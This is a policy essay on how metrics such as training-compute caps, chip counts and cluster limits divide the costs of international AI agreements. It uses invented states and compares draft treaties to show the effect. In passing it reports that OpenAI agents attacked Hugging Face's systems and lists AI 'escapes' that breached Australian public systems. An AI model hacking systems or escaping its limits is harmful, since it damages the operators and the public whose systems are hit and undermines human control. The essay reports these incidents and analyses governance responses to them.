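# How the Choice of Metric Divides the Costs of International AI Limits

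## How can the same AI limit cost some states more than others?

An international AI limit is an agreement in which states accept a ceiling on the AI systems they build, the means of building them, or the pace of development. Its drafters must choose an enforcement metric, the quantity used to decide whether a state has complied. This could be the number of chips or researchers, the amount of computation, or the abilities of the finished system. States have very different amounts of each, so the same rule can set one state back by years and barely affect another.

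As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits AI development. The current debate about such an agreement began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning research in which AI systems help to build their successors. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. The signatories also pointed to the cost of slowing down alone, writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to do so.

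In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also promised that pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An official in Beijing could fairly take this to mean that China would bear the burden. On 14 September, Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown because America must stay ahead of China, while Xi Jinping was in New Delhi offering developing economies a China-led open-source AI network. Hsiao added that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the two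 countries may not be achievable.

### What a limit can count

Most proposals start from compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In a training run, a developer passes data through a model for weeks or months and adjusts the model along the way. The size of the run is the total FLOP it uses, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 29,000 H100s.

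Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from the research group Epoch AI, is to divide a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit number formats by the H100's. By this method, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's B200 and B300 each equal about 2.5, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

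Even the H100-equivalent is not quite neutral. ChinaTalk cautions against relying only on operations per second, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that the maturity of Huawei's software determines how much of the hardware's capacity customers use. An agreement that used H100-equivalents would count those customers' chips against the limit at a peak speed they may never reach.

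The main candidates for an enforcement metric are these:

- The size of a single training run, in FLOP. Several draft treaties set their thresholds this way.
- The number of chips a state holds, makes or imports. Counting them well requires a chip registry, a record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is.
- The electric power of data centers, which outsiders can estimate from above.
- The compute that companies spend on research and development, with no ceiling on what they spend serving customers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses this as his example of pacing.
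- People, either as a count of researchers or as a per-capita limit, an allowance proportional to a state's population.
- What a finished model can do, usually a score on tests. This is a capability limit.

Different kinds of rules can apply to each metric. An absolute cap sets the same fixed ceiling for every state, whatever its size or current position. Other rules scale the allowance to population, or reduce it from a baseline, which is the starting level or date negotiators use to calculate each state's share. The metrics also differ in measurability, which is how reliably outsiders who don't trust a state can check its figure.

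### How unequally states hold compute

There is no public registry of the world's chip holdings, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip imports, last updated on 12 November 2026 from customs records and domestic production data. Others use satellite photographs or company disclosures. They agree that the United States is far ahead of China, but their estimates of the gap differ considerably, mostly because they count different things.

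Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in late October, put the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at about 9 to 1, but the ratio between one leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1.

Annual chip output looks much more lopsided. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites 2026 estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents from the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Some of the difference arises because IFP counts all US output while Somala and Bye count only Nvidia's, and uncertainty about Huawei's factories probably explains the rest. On either estimate, the US-to-China ratio is well above the ratio for existing chips if a treaty counts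 new production, presumably because China's stock includes Nvidia hardware that its companies bought abroad in earlier years.

A third way to compare computing power is by individual site. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated in November 2026 that it was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI converts the electric power that OpenAI has disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 21 times Horinger's total. The same analysis concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A ceiling on chips would therefore also restrict a lot of ordinary computing.

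The two leading states have far more AI computing power than any others. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to contain less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea are rich countries with large electronics or research sectors, but they have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Most other states have close to no advanced AI computing power.

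### When a limit binds

A limit binds when it makes a state do less than it otherwise would. If a state plans to reach a level *x* and the ceiling is *L*, it gives up *x* − *L* when *x* is above *L* and nothing when *x* is below. Two states can therefore sign the same limit and only one of them changes its behavior.

The value of *x* is hard to establish because it is a plan, often a secret one, and it grows over time. A ceiling with plenty of room today may bind in two years, and a state that expects to grow will count that future loss when it decides whether to sign. *x* is also a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Parrack argues that US companies might lose little by slowing down, because rushing causes setbacks of its own. He lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release that have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If he is right, the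 realistic *x* for the United States is lower than its companies' announced plans, and a limit would require less sacrifice. But any government in a negotiation has an incentive to exaggerate its plans and then ask for credit for abandoning them.

### Four kinds of cost

The cost people usually have in mind is lost progress, which only a binding limit imposes. This loss is not proportional to the compute a state gives up, because research parallelizes imperfectly. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage may make its research about 1.9 times faster, which is close to the square root of the advantage. If the same relation held for a lab that lost half its compute, its research would slow by about 30 percent. This figure is rough, but it means that counting chips gained and lost is a poor way to measure the harm to each side.

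States also pay to comply, whether or not the limit binds. Compliance means filing reports, installing monitoring equipment and employing people who understand both. Much of this expense is fixed, so a country with one modest data center pays more per chip than a country with hundreds. Delay could easily cost more than compliance. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centers and found that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US facility more than $500 million over its life, over 5 percent of its total value. Doubling the facility's electricity price would cost less. The United States ties with the United Arab Emirates for first place in their ranking of countries by competitiveness, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. An approval procedure that delayed new sites in only some countries would move investment across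 borders, even if its published fee were the same everywhere.

Inspection is another burden, because it can expose a state's secrets. The Horinger study shows what outsiders can and cannot learn about a data center without entering it. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, inferred 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and used Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips filled the racks. Their 90 percent range for the chips in operation runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four. Inspectors who needed a tighter figure would have to go inside, which could expose customer lists, chip designs, the files that make up the models, and perhaps military users. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do. A company accepts such access from its own country's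 institutions more readily than a state accepts it from a rival's. The United States also has reason to object, since Parrack warns that frontier labs are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state even without foreign visitors.

The last cost is dependence on another state's permission. A country that makes no advanced chips already needs that permission to get them, and the terms can change. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a rule the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute. Such a control affects even customers who never take delivery of a chip. The following month, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, said the United States could bargain with China over such controls or enforce them strictly, but would more likely do something in between. The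 harm to buyers comes partly from this uncertainty. If a treaty had chip-making states issue the licenses, a buyer could comply fully and still lose its supply over an unrelated dispute.

These costs have no common unit, and a drafter can often lower one only by raising another. A looser ceiling restricts the leading state's research less. A stricter count subjects every state to more inspections, including states that were never going to reach the ceiling.

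### Equal rules and even-handed rules

Formal equality, meaning that the same rule applies to every state, is easy to satisfy. A treaty that barred every state from operating an AI data center in Tennessee would be formally equal, though the burden would fall mainly on the United States. Even-handedness is a harder test because it requires a division of costs that no state could reasonably call rigged, judged by effects as well as wording. The test depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonably", which has at least three defensible interpretations.

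One is equal sacrifice, which means each state should give up as much as the others, but states can disagree about how to measure "as much". If the United States and China start at Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 and each retires a tenth of its compute, the United States gives up nine times as many chips as China, yet the ratio stays 9 to 1. An American negotiator would stress the larger American cut, and a Chinese negotiator would stress the unchanged ratio. Equal sacrifice also rewards whoever built fastest before the baseline date, which gives every government that expects a treaty a reason to build.

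Equal entitlement gives each party the same allowance, regardless of what it has now. The parties might be states or people, and the two versions favor very different countries. The usual objection is that compute, unlike the atmosphere, exists because someone paid for it, and that this spending should give them some claim to it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on compute clusters at some $670 billion. A defender can reply that the present distribution is not purely the result of thrift and skill. According to Somala and Bye, US export controls account for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up, and it is strange to treat a lead as an entitlement when one government has been working to stop others from closing it.

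On a third view, the states responsible for the risk should carry the cost of reducing it. Amodei's case for pacing rests partly on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Parrack's list of that summer's escapes includes two Australian systems, a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app. Australia has no major known concentration of AI chips, yet an American company's software breached its public systems. By this standard, the United States owes a great deal more than Australia, which owes very little. But the standard assigns costs by past harm, while a limit governs systems that nobody has built yet. A latecomer with poor safeguards might create more danger per FLOP than the present leader does. It is also unclear which state is responsible when a company has its headquarters in one country, its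 chips in a second and its customers everywhere.

A proposal can be fair by one of these three tests and unfair by another, and there is no neutral fourth test to settle the disagreement.

### Three invented states

Real figures are uncertain and go out of date within months, so the table uses fixed, **invented figures** for three states to make a rule's effects easier to trace. Leader and Challenger have loosely American and Chinese proportions, but no entry is an estimate for a real country.

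| | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 1,400 million | 50 million |
| AI chips held | 10 million | 1.25 million | 50,000 |
| Largest planned training run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Capability score of best model | 150 | 140 | 110 |
| Source of chips | Makes its own | Makes half, imports half | Imports all |

The capability score is a made-up index on which a higher number means more capable. Leader's self-sufficiency is also a simplification, because in reality Nvidia designs its chips in California and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them.

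The gaps between the three states depend on the metric. Leader has 8 times as many chips as Challenger and plans a run 10 times as large, but its best model is only 10 points ahead. It has 200 times as many chips as Importer and plans a run 1,000 times as large. Leader has one chip for every 30 people, Importer one for every 1,000 and Challenger one for every 1,120, so Importer ranks slightly above Challenger per person despite having by far the fewest chips.

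The size of a state's training run is also not proportional to the number of chips it owns. If every chip in the table were an H100 running for 100 days at 40 percent of its speed, Leader's run would occupy about 290,000 chips (about 3 percent of its stock), Challenger's 29,000, and Importer's 290 (less than 1 percent of its stock). Importer already owns enough chips to attempt a run of Challenger's size, but it lacks the money, the staff or the wish to do so. A ceiling on training runs would not affect its present plans, while a supplier's refusal to sell it more chips would affect it at once.

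## Which states does an absolute cap on training compute bind?

Some absolute caps on training compute bind only the leading states on the day they take effect. Only a few developers can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so most states could accept a cap at that level without changing their plans. How long a cap binds only the leaders depends on where it is set and on how fast developers learn to build the same model with less compute.

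### How a training cap works

A training cap sets a maximum total FLOP for any single training run. An inspector in the data center can work out the total from the chips and the length of the run. Someone who knows the model's design can use a rule of thumb instead:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active for each token. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that training.

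Drafters then have to decide which computation counts as part of a training run. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced good results. A cap on pretraining alone would encourage developers to move work into post-training. No training cap covers inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

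An agreement can ban training runs above a FLOP threshold, or it can allow them but require a license, an inspection or just a report. Several proposals combine a ban with a lower threshold for supervision, so a state whose training runs are well below the ban threshold may still be supervised.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a complete draft treaty. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

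| What the draft counts | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training, mainly of models older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of connected chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Supervision in a declared facility |

The cluster limit makes the FLOP limits harder to evade. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s working in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unsupervised cluster could run experiments but could hardly complete a banned run.

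Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but they want to stop dangerous systems before they exist, and nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead, because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance and they consider the number relatively easy to define and measure. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for using a numerical limit to avoid arguments over wording. They also say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that their thresholds are deliberately low guesses.

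Training compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, so a developer with inefficient methods reaches the cap with a weaker model than a developer with efficient ones.

MIRI's 10^24 FLOP ban would have bound far more than the leaders even when it was published. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the largest model of its day. The draft would let people keep using these models but would restrict further training of them.

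The supervised range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, matters more to smaller states than the ban does. Before a run in this range can start, on-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing. The developer has to submit its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. If a country of ten million people wanted to train a 10^23 FLOP model for its own language, the ban wouldn't apply, but either the United States or China could stop the project.

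That country would have little influence over the thresholds. The draft's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and each member can veto changes. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The technical body can also grant exceptions, even above the ban, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these are also subject to veto. Staying outside the treaty would not avoid its restrictions, because the draft denies non-parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use. The authors defend the arrangement as reflecting who holds power in AI now. That may be realistic, but a state with no seat would be justified in treating any exemption as temporary.

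### Proposed ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four specify a ceiling on training compute. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column below adds the number of H100s that could reach each ceiling in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

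| Proposal | Ban above | License or monitoring above | H100s to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |

The highest ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24. If all the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus worked on one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take less than a month. Horinger would reach 10^25 in under four days and 10^24 in about nine hours. A ban at 10^27 would therefore mostly affect American sites for now, while a ban at 10^24 would cover what a modest company could train.

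A proposal's limit on processing speed may be stricter than its cap on total FLOP. *A Narrow Path* limits speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* limits it to 10^20. The lower limit is roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. If it applies to the cluster that does the training, a run at 40 percent of peak speed would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and a 100-day run would end at about 3.5 × 10^25. Under the same assumptions, the limit in *Keep the Future Human* would allow ten times as much training compute in 100 days. The two proposals could therefore bind quite different groups of developers, even with the same cap on total FLOP.

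### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union already uses a training compute threshold, which triggers extra duties rather than a ban. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, so American and Chinese developers must do much of the work.

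*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly recommends that regulators update their thresholds as technology and markets change, and combine them with other metrics. If a presumption is mistaken, the developer has to do some paperwork and argue with the Commission, but under a ban the same mistake would mean losing the model.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover many more developers over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold. A regulator that wants to supervise only the most advanced developers will raise it. The parties to a ban on dangerous systems would instead need to lower their ceiling, because each year a developer needs less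 compute to build a system of a given ability. A government could therefore sign a treaty expecting its ceiling to rise, as the European threshold might, and later find that it falls.

### One cap, three states

Among the invented states, Leader plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP, Challenger one of 10^26 and Importer one of 10^24.

| Cap | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | At the ceiling | 10-fold room | 1,000-fold room |
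| 10^26 FLOP | 10-fold cut | At the ceiling | 100-fold room |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100-fold cut | 10-fold cut | 10-fold room |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000-fold cut | 100-fold cut | At the ceiling |

Of these four ceilings, only 10^26 binds Leader alone. A ceiling of 10^27 binds no state. At 10^25, Leader's planned run shrinks 100-fold and Challenger's 10-fold, while Importer could still make its run ten times larger.

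The 10^25 cap gives all states the same entitlement, but their sacrifices are unequal, because Leader must cut its planned training run by 99 percent and Challenger by 90 percent. Neither comparison shows whether Leader keeps its advantage, since Leader can still use its remaining chips for other purposes.

Importer's tenfold room under the cap could disappear quickly. In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the compute behind frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If Importer's ambitions grew at that rate, its planned run would reach the cap in 17 to 20 months. Importer may have no such ambitions, but a government that signs an agreement for ten or twenty years has to consider what it might want later.

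### The leader may already be under the cap

Leader's planned run of 10^27 FLOP may be larger than any that a real leading company has needed so far. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

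The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post added that Anthropic's number includes post-training. If so, the total was below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning counted.

Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the company's next large pretraining run might take 1.5 × 10^27. If those guesses are right, a cap of 10^26 would bind Anthropic's biggest projects but not most of its releases. A cap of 10^27 would bind none of its released models but would cut the next large run's compute by a third. Nesov also estimates that methods developed in 2026 make training about three times as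 efficient. If so, a developer that has them could now build a model as good as Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP, the lower of the two caps.

These are one outsider's guesses, and Nesov revised some of them after the disclosure, roughly halving an estimate of the compute behind an earlier Claude model. Rival governments would be guessing about each other's secret projects, where even an observer as careful as Nesov would probably have less information than about an American company that sells its models to the public.

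Kaplan's figure also gives reason to doubt that the most advanced developer reaches a ceiling first. Suppose Leader can train a certain model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, while Challenger, using older methods, needs 2 × 10^26. A cap of 10^26 FLOP prevents Challenger from training the model but not Leader. The United States and China may not fit this pattern, since Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as near the state of the art in August 2025. Still, a training cap favors whoever has the most efficient methods, which may not be the state with the fewest chips.

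A similar worry applies to domestic laws such as California's frontier AI law, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. The threshold may not be the reason, because the legislature had narrowed the law in other ways after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. But any law that covers only models above 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models that Kaplan describes.

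### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Developers keep reducing the computation needed to train an equally good model by improving model designs, data and training methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a training run of *C* FLOP *t* years from now will produce a model as good as one that would take *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP today.

The MIRI draft uses a 2024 estimate of 3 for *g*, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6. The paper combines many tests of AI models into a single scale of ability, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

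| Years from now | What a fixed cap permits, in today's FLOP: *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | Cap needed to hold ability constant: *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The cap would delay both states without permanently stopping either. At the sixfold rate, Challenger could build the model it originally planned, within the cap, after about 15 months, and Leader could build its own after 31 months. At the threefold rate, the delays are 25 and 50 months.

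Efficiency gains may be slower under a treaty. Developers need chips to test new methods, so an agreement that restricted their experiments as well as their largest runs would slow research. Many improvements also work better in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If most gains are like this, developers held to small runs would benefit less than the sixfold figure suggests, and a low cap would remain effective longer than a high one.

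Sudden algorithmic advances are also a risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Partly for this reason, they propose banning research that advances toward superintelligence. Without the ban, they expect the size of the clusters that need monitoring to fall threefold a year until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress. On that estimate, a cap that stopped all growth in training runs but didn't restrict research would address only the smaller part of the problem.

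### Lowering the cap

If the parties want a cap to keep limiting ability, they have to lower it over time. A cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls sixfold a year drops below 10^24, the size of Importer's planned run, after about 15 months, or about 25 months if it falls threefold a year. From then on the treaty forbids a project its drafters originally allowed. In the third year of the sixfold schedule, the cap drops below 10^23, and the language model of the country of ten million becomes illegal.

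Whether this is a real loss depends on who has the new methods. If Importer has them, then after 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate it could build the model it wanted with 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and the lower cap would still allow ten times that much. If the improvements remain trade secrets of companies in Leader and Challenger, Importer would still need the full 10^24 and have no room left. Under the same cap, a company with the new methods could train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute at the start.

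Sharing the methods would solve Importer's problem, and a proposal called Plan A, which backslashN discusses, would make algorithmic advances public. Plan A assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. People on the forum worry that frontier training now takes so little compute that this assumption may soon fail, or already has. Publishing the methods would let a small state do more with its permitted run, but it would help a secret project in the same way. A treaty that kept methods secret would avoid helping secret projects but leave small states to bear the burden of a falling cap. I can find no way to avoid this choice under a falling cap, short of stopping the research.

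### Small clusters

Lower caps also require inspectors to look at smaller clusters. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s, which are hard to hide, but a run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs only 290. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimates rise to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centers with more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these sites do no frontier AI work, but inspectors would still need some way to rule them out.

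MIRI's cluster limit is lower still, at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but universities, hospitals and small companies can exceed it. One small university cluster in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten examined draws about half a megawatt. If AI chips used all of that power, the cluster would hold roughly 500 H100-equivalents, about 30 times the limit. The limit also allows fewer chips as chips get faster. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, counts as 20, so a laboratory that buys one would need supervision. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8.

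Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger supervised data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. They are probably right about a university near a large commercial data center. But a small state may have no suitable building, and the draft gives each party 120 days to locate its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Such a state would have to pay for a site, staff and inspections to comply with a treaty whose ban on large training runs did not affect it. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would require far less consolidation and inspection, but it might not bind the leader.

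## Does an equal cap lock in the leader's advantage?

An equal cap on training can restrict the leading state most at first but still benefit it most in the long run. The 10^25 FLOP cap cuts Leader's planned run more than Challenger's, but it applies only to new training. Leader keeps the models it has already trained, its better methods and its larger stock of chips. A developer with weaker methods can often compensate with a larger run, so the cap takes away one of Challenger's main ways of catching up.

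The opposite view is that a leader that reaches an equal cap must stop there while the others catch up. Both arguments are partly right. Which one matters more depends on what a government counts as its lead.

### Leader and Challenger under one ceiling

Suppose Leader's methods are three times as efficient as Challenger's, so Challenger needs 3 FLOP to match what Leader does with 1. The table shows how much compute Challenger would need to match each of Leader's runs.

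| | No cap | Cap of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's run, in its own FLOP | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Leader's run, in Challenger's FLOP | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Challenger's run | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Leader's advantage in training | 30 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Leader's advantage in chips | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The cap cuts Leader's training advantage from 30:1 to 3:1, because Leader can no longer train on a larger scale than Challenger. The remaining advantage comes entirely from Leader's better methods.

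A government that looked only at the fall from 30 to 3 would overestimate how much the cap helps Challenger, because the time Challenger needs to catch up falls by less. Without a cap, Challenger can catch up through larger runs as well as better methods. If its runs grow fourfold a year and its efficiency sixfold, it can match the model Leader could train today after about 13 months. Under the cap, the gap is smaller, but Challenger can close it only through better methods, which takes about 7 months. If efficiency instead grows threefold a year, catching up takes 16 months without the cap and 12 months with it.

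The cap also doesn't limit the number of runs. If all the chips were H100s, Leader could train about 3,400 models of 10^25 FLOP at once and Challenger about 430. No country would use all its chips this way, but a developer with enough chips for more runs can try more designs and keep the best one.

The 8-to-1 gap in chips matters again once the models are ready for use. If both states had equally good models and each copy filled one chip, Leader could run 10 million copies and Challenger 1.25 million. For a company selling AI services or an army using AI agents for hacking, the number of copies may matter more than a modest difference in quality.

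Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of new data centers they can build. If such a limit let Leader and Challenger each add a million chips a year, Leader would have 15 million after five years and Challenger 6.25 million. The ratio would fall to 2.4 to 1, although Leader would still have 8.75 million more chips. This assumes that Challenger could obtain its million chips every year, and it imports half its supply.

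### Old models and new methods

The lock-in complaint is strongest for models trained before the treaty. Suppose Leader finished a 10^26 FLOP run just before the cap took effect. Because Leader has better methods, Challenger would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match the model with its current methods, which is 30 times what the cap allows. Under the cap, Challenger would need about 23 months to catch up if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 37 months if it improves threefold. Without a treaty, Challenger could also have used larger runs and matched the model in four or five months. Leader would need 15 to 25 months to train a better model under the cap, but it would have the best model in the world during that time.

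A treaty could require Leader to delete the older model, but deletion is very hard to verify because a copy of the model's files fits on ordinary storage equipment. A ban on running the older model would be somewhat easier to check, at least in supervised data centers, but customers who already depended on it would object. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, which is convenient for everyone and most valuable to whoever has the best ones.

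The gap in methods could also grow. Leader can use the chips it no longer needs for large training runs to test new designs, unless the treaty restricts that too. Parrack's square-root relation implies that eight times as many chips would make research about 2.8 times as fast. Under a milder assumption, that Leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year and Challenger's threefold, the gap in methods doubles every year, from 3 to 6 to 12. Leader's training advantage is then back at 30 to 1 after about three years and four months.

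But methods spread as researchers publish, change jobs and reconstruct what their rivals have done, and as spies steal secrets. If Leader's efficiency grew sixfold a year and Challenger copied every improvement six months later, Leader's efficiency advantage would settle at about 2.4 to 1. So whether the cap lets Challenger catch up depends less on the level of the cap than on how fast Leader's methods spread, which treaty drafters cannot specify.

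### Chinese readings of the slowdown debate

Chinese state media made the lock-in complaint within days of Amodei's September essay. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China. Three days after the editorial, the newspaper extended the charge to the American officials who had rejected Amodei's proposal. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. One of them, the telecom industry expert Ma Jihua, did not expect any company to slow down and said they all wanted others to do so while they kept running.

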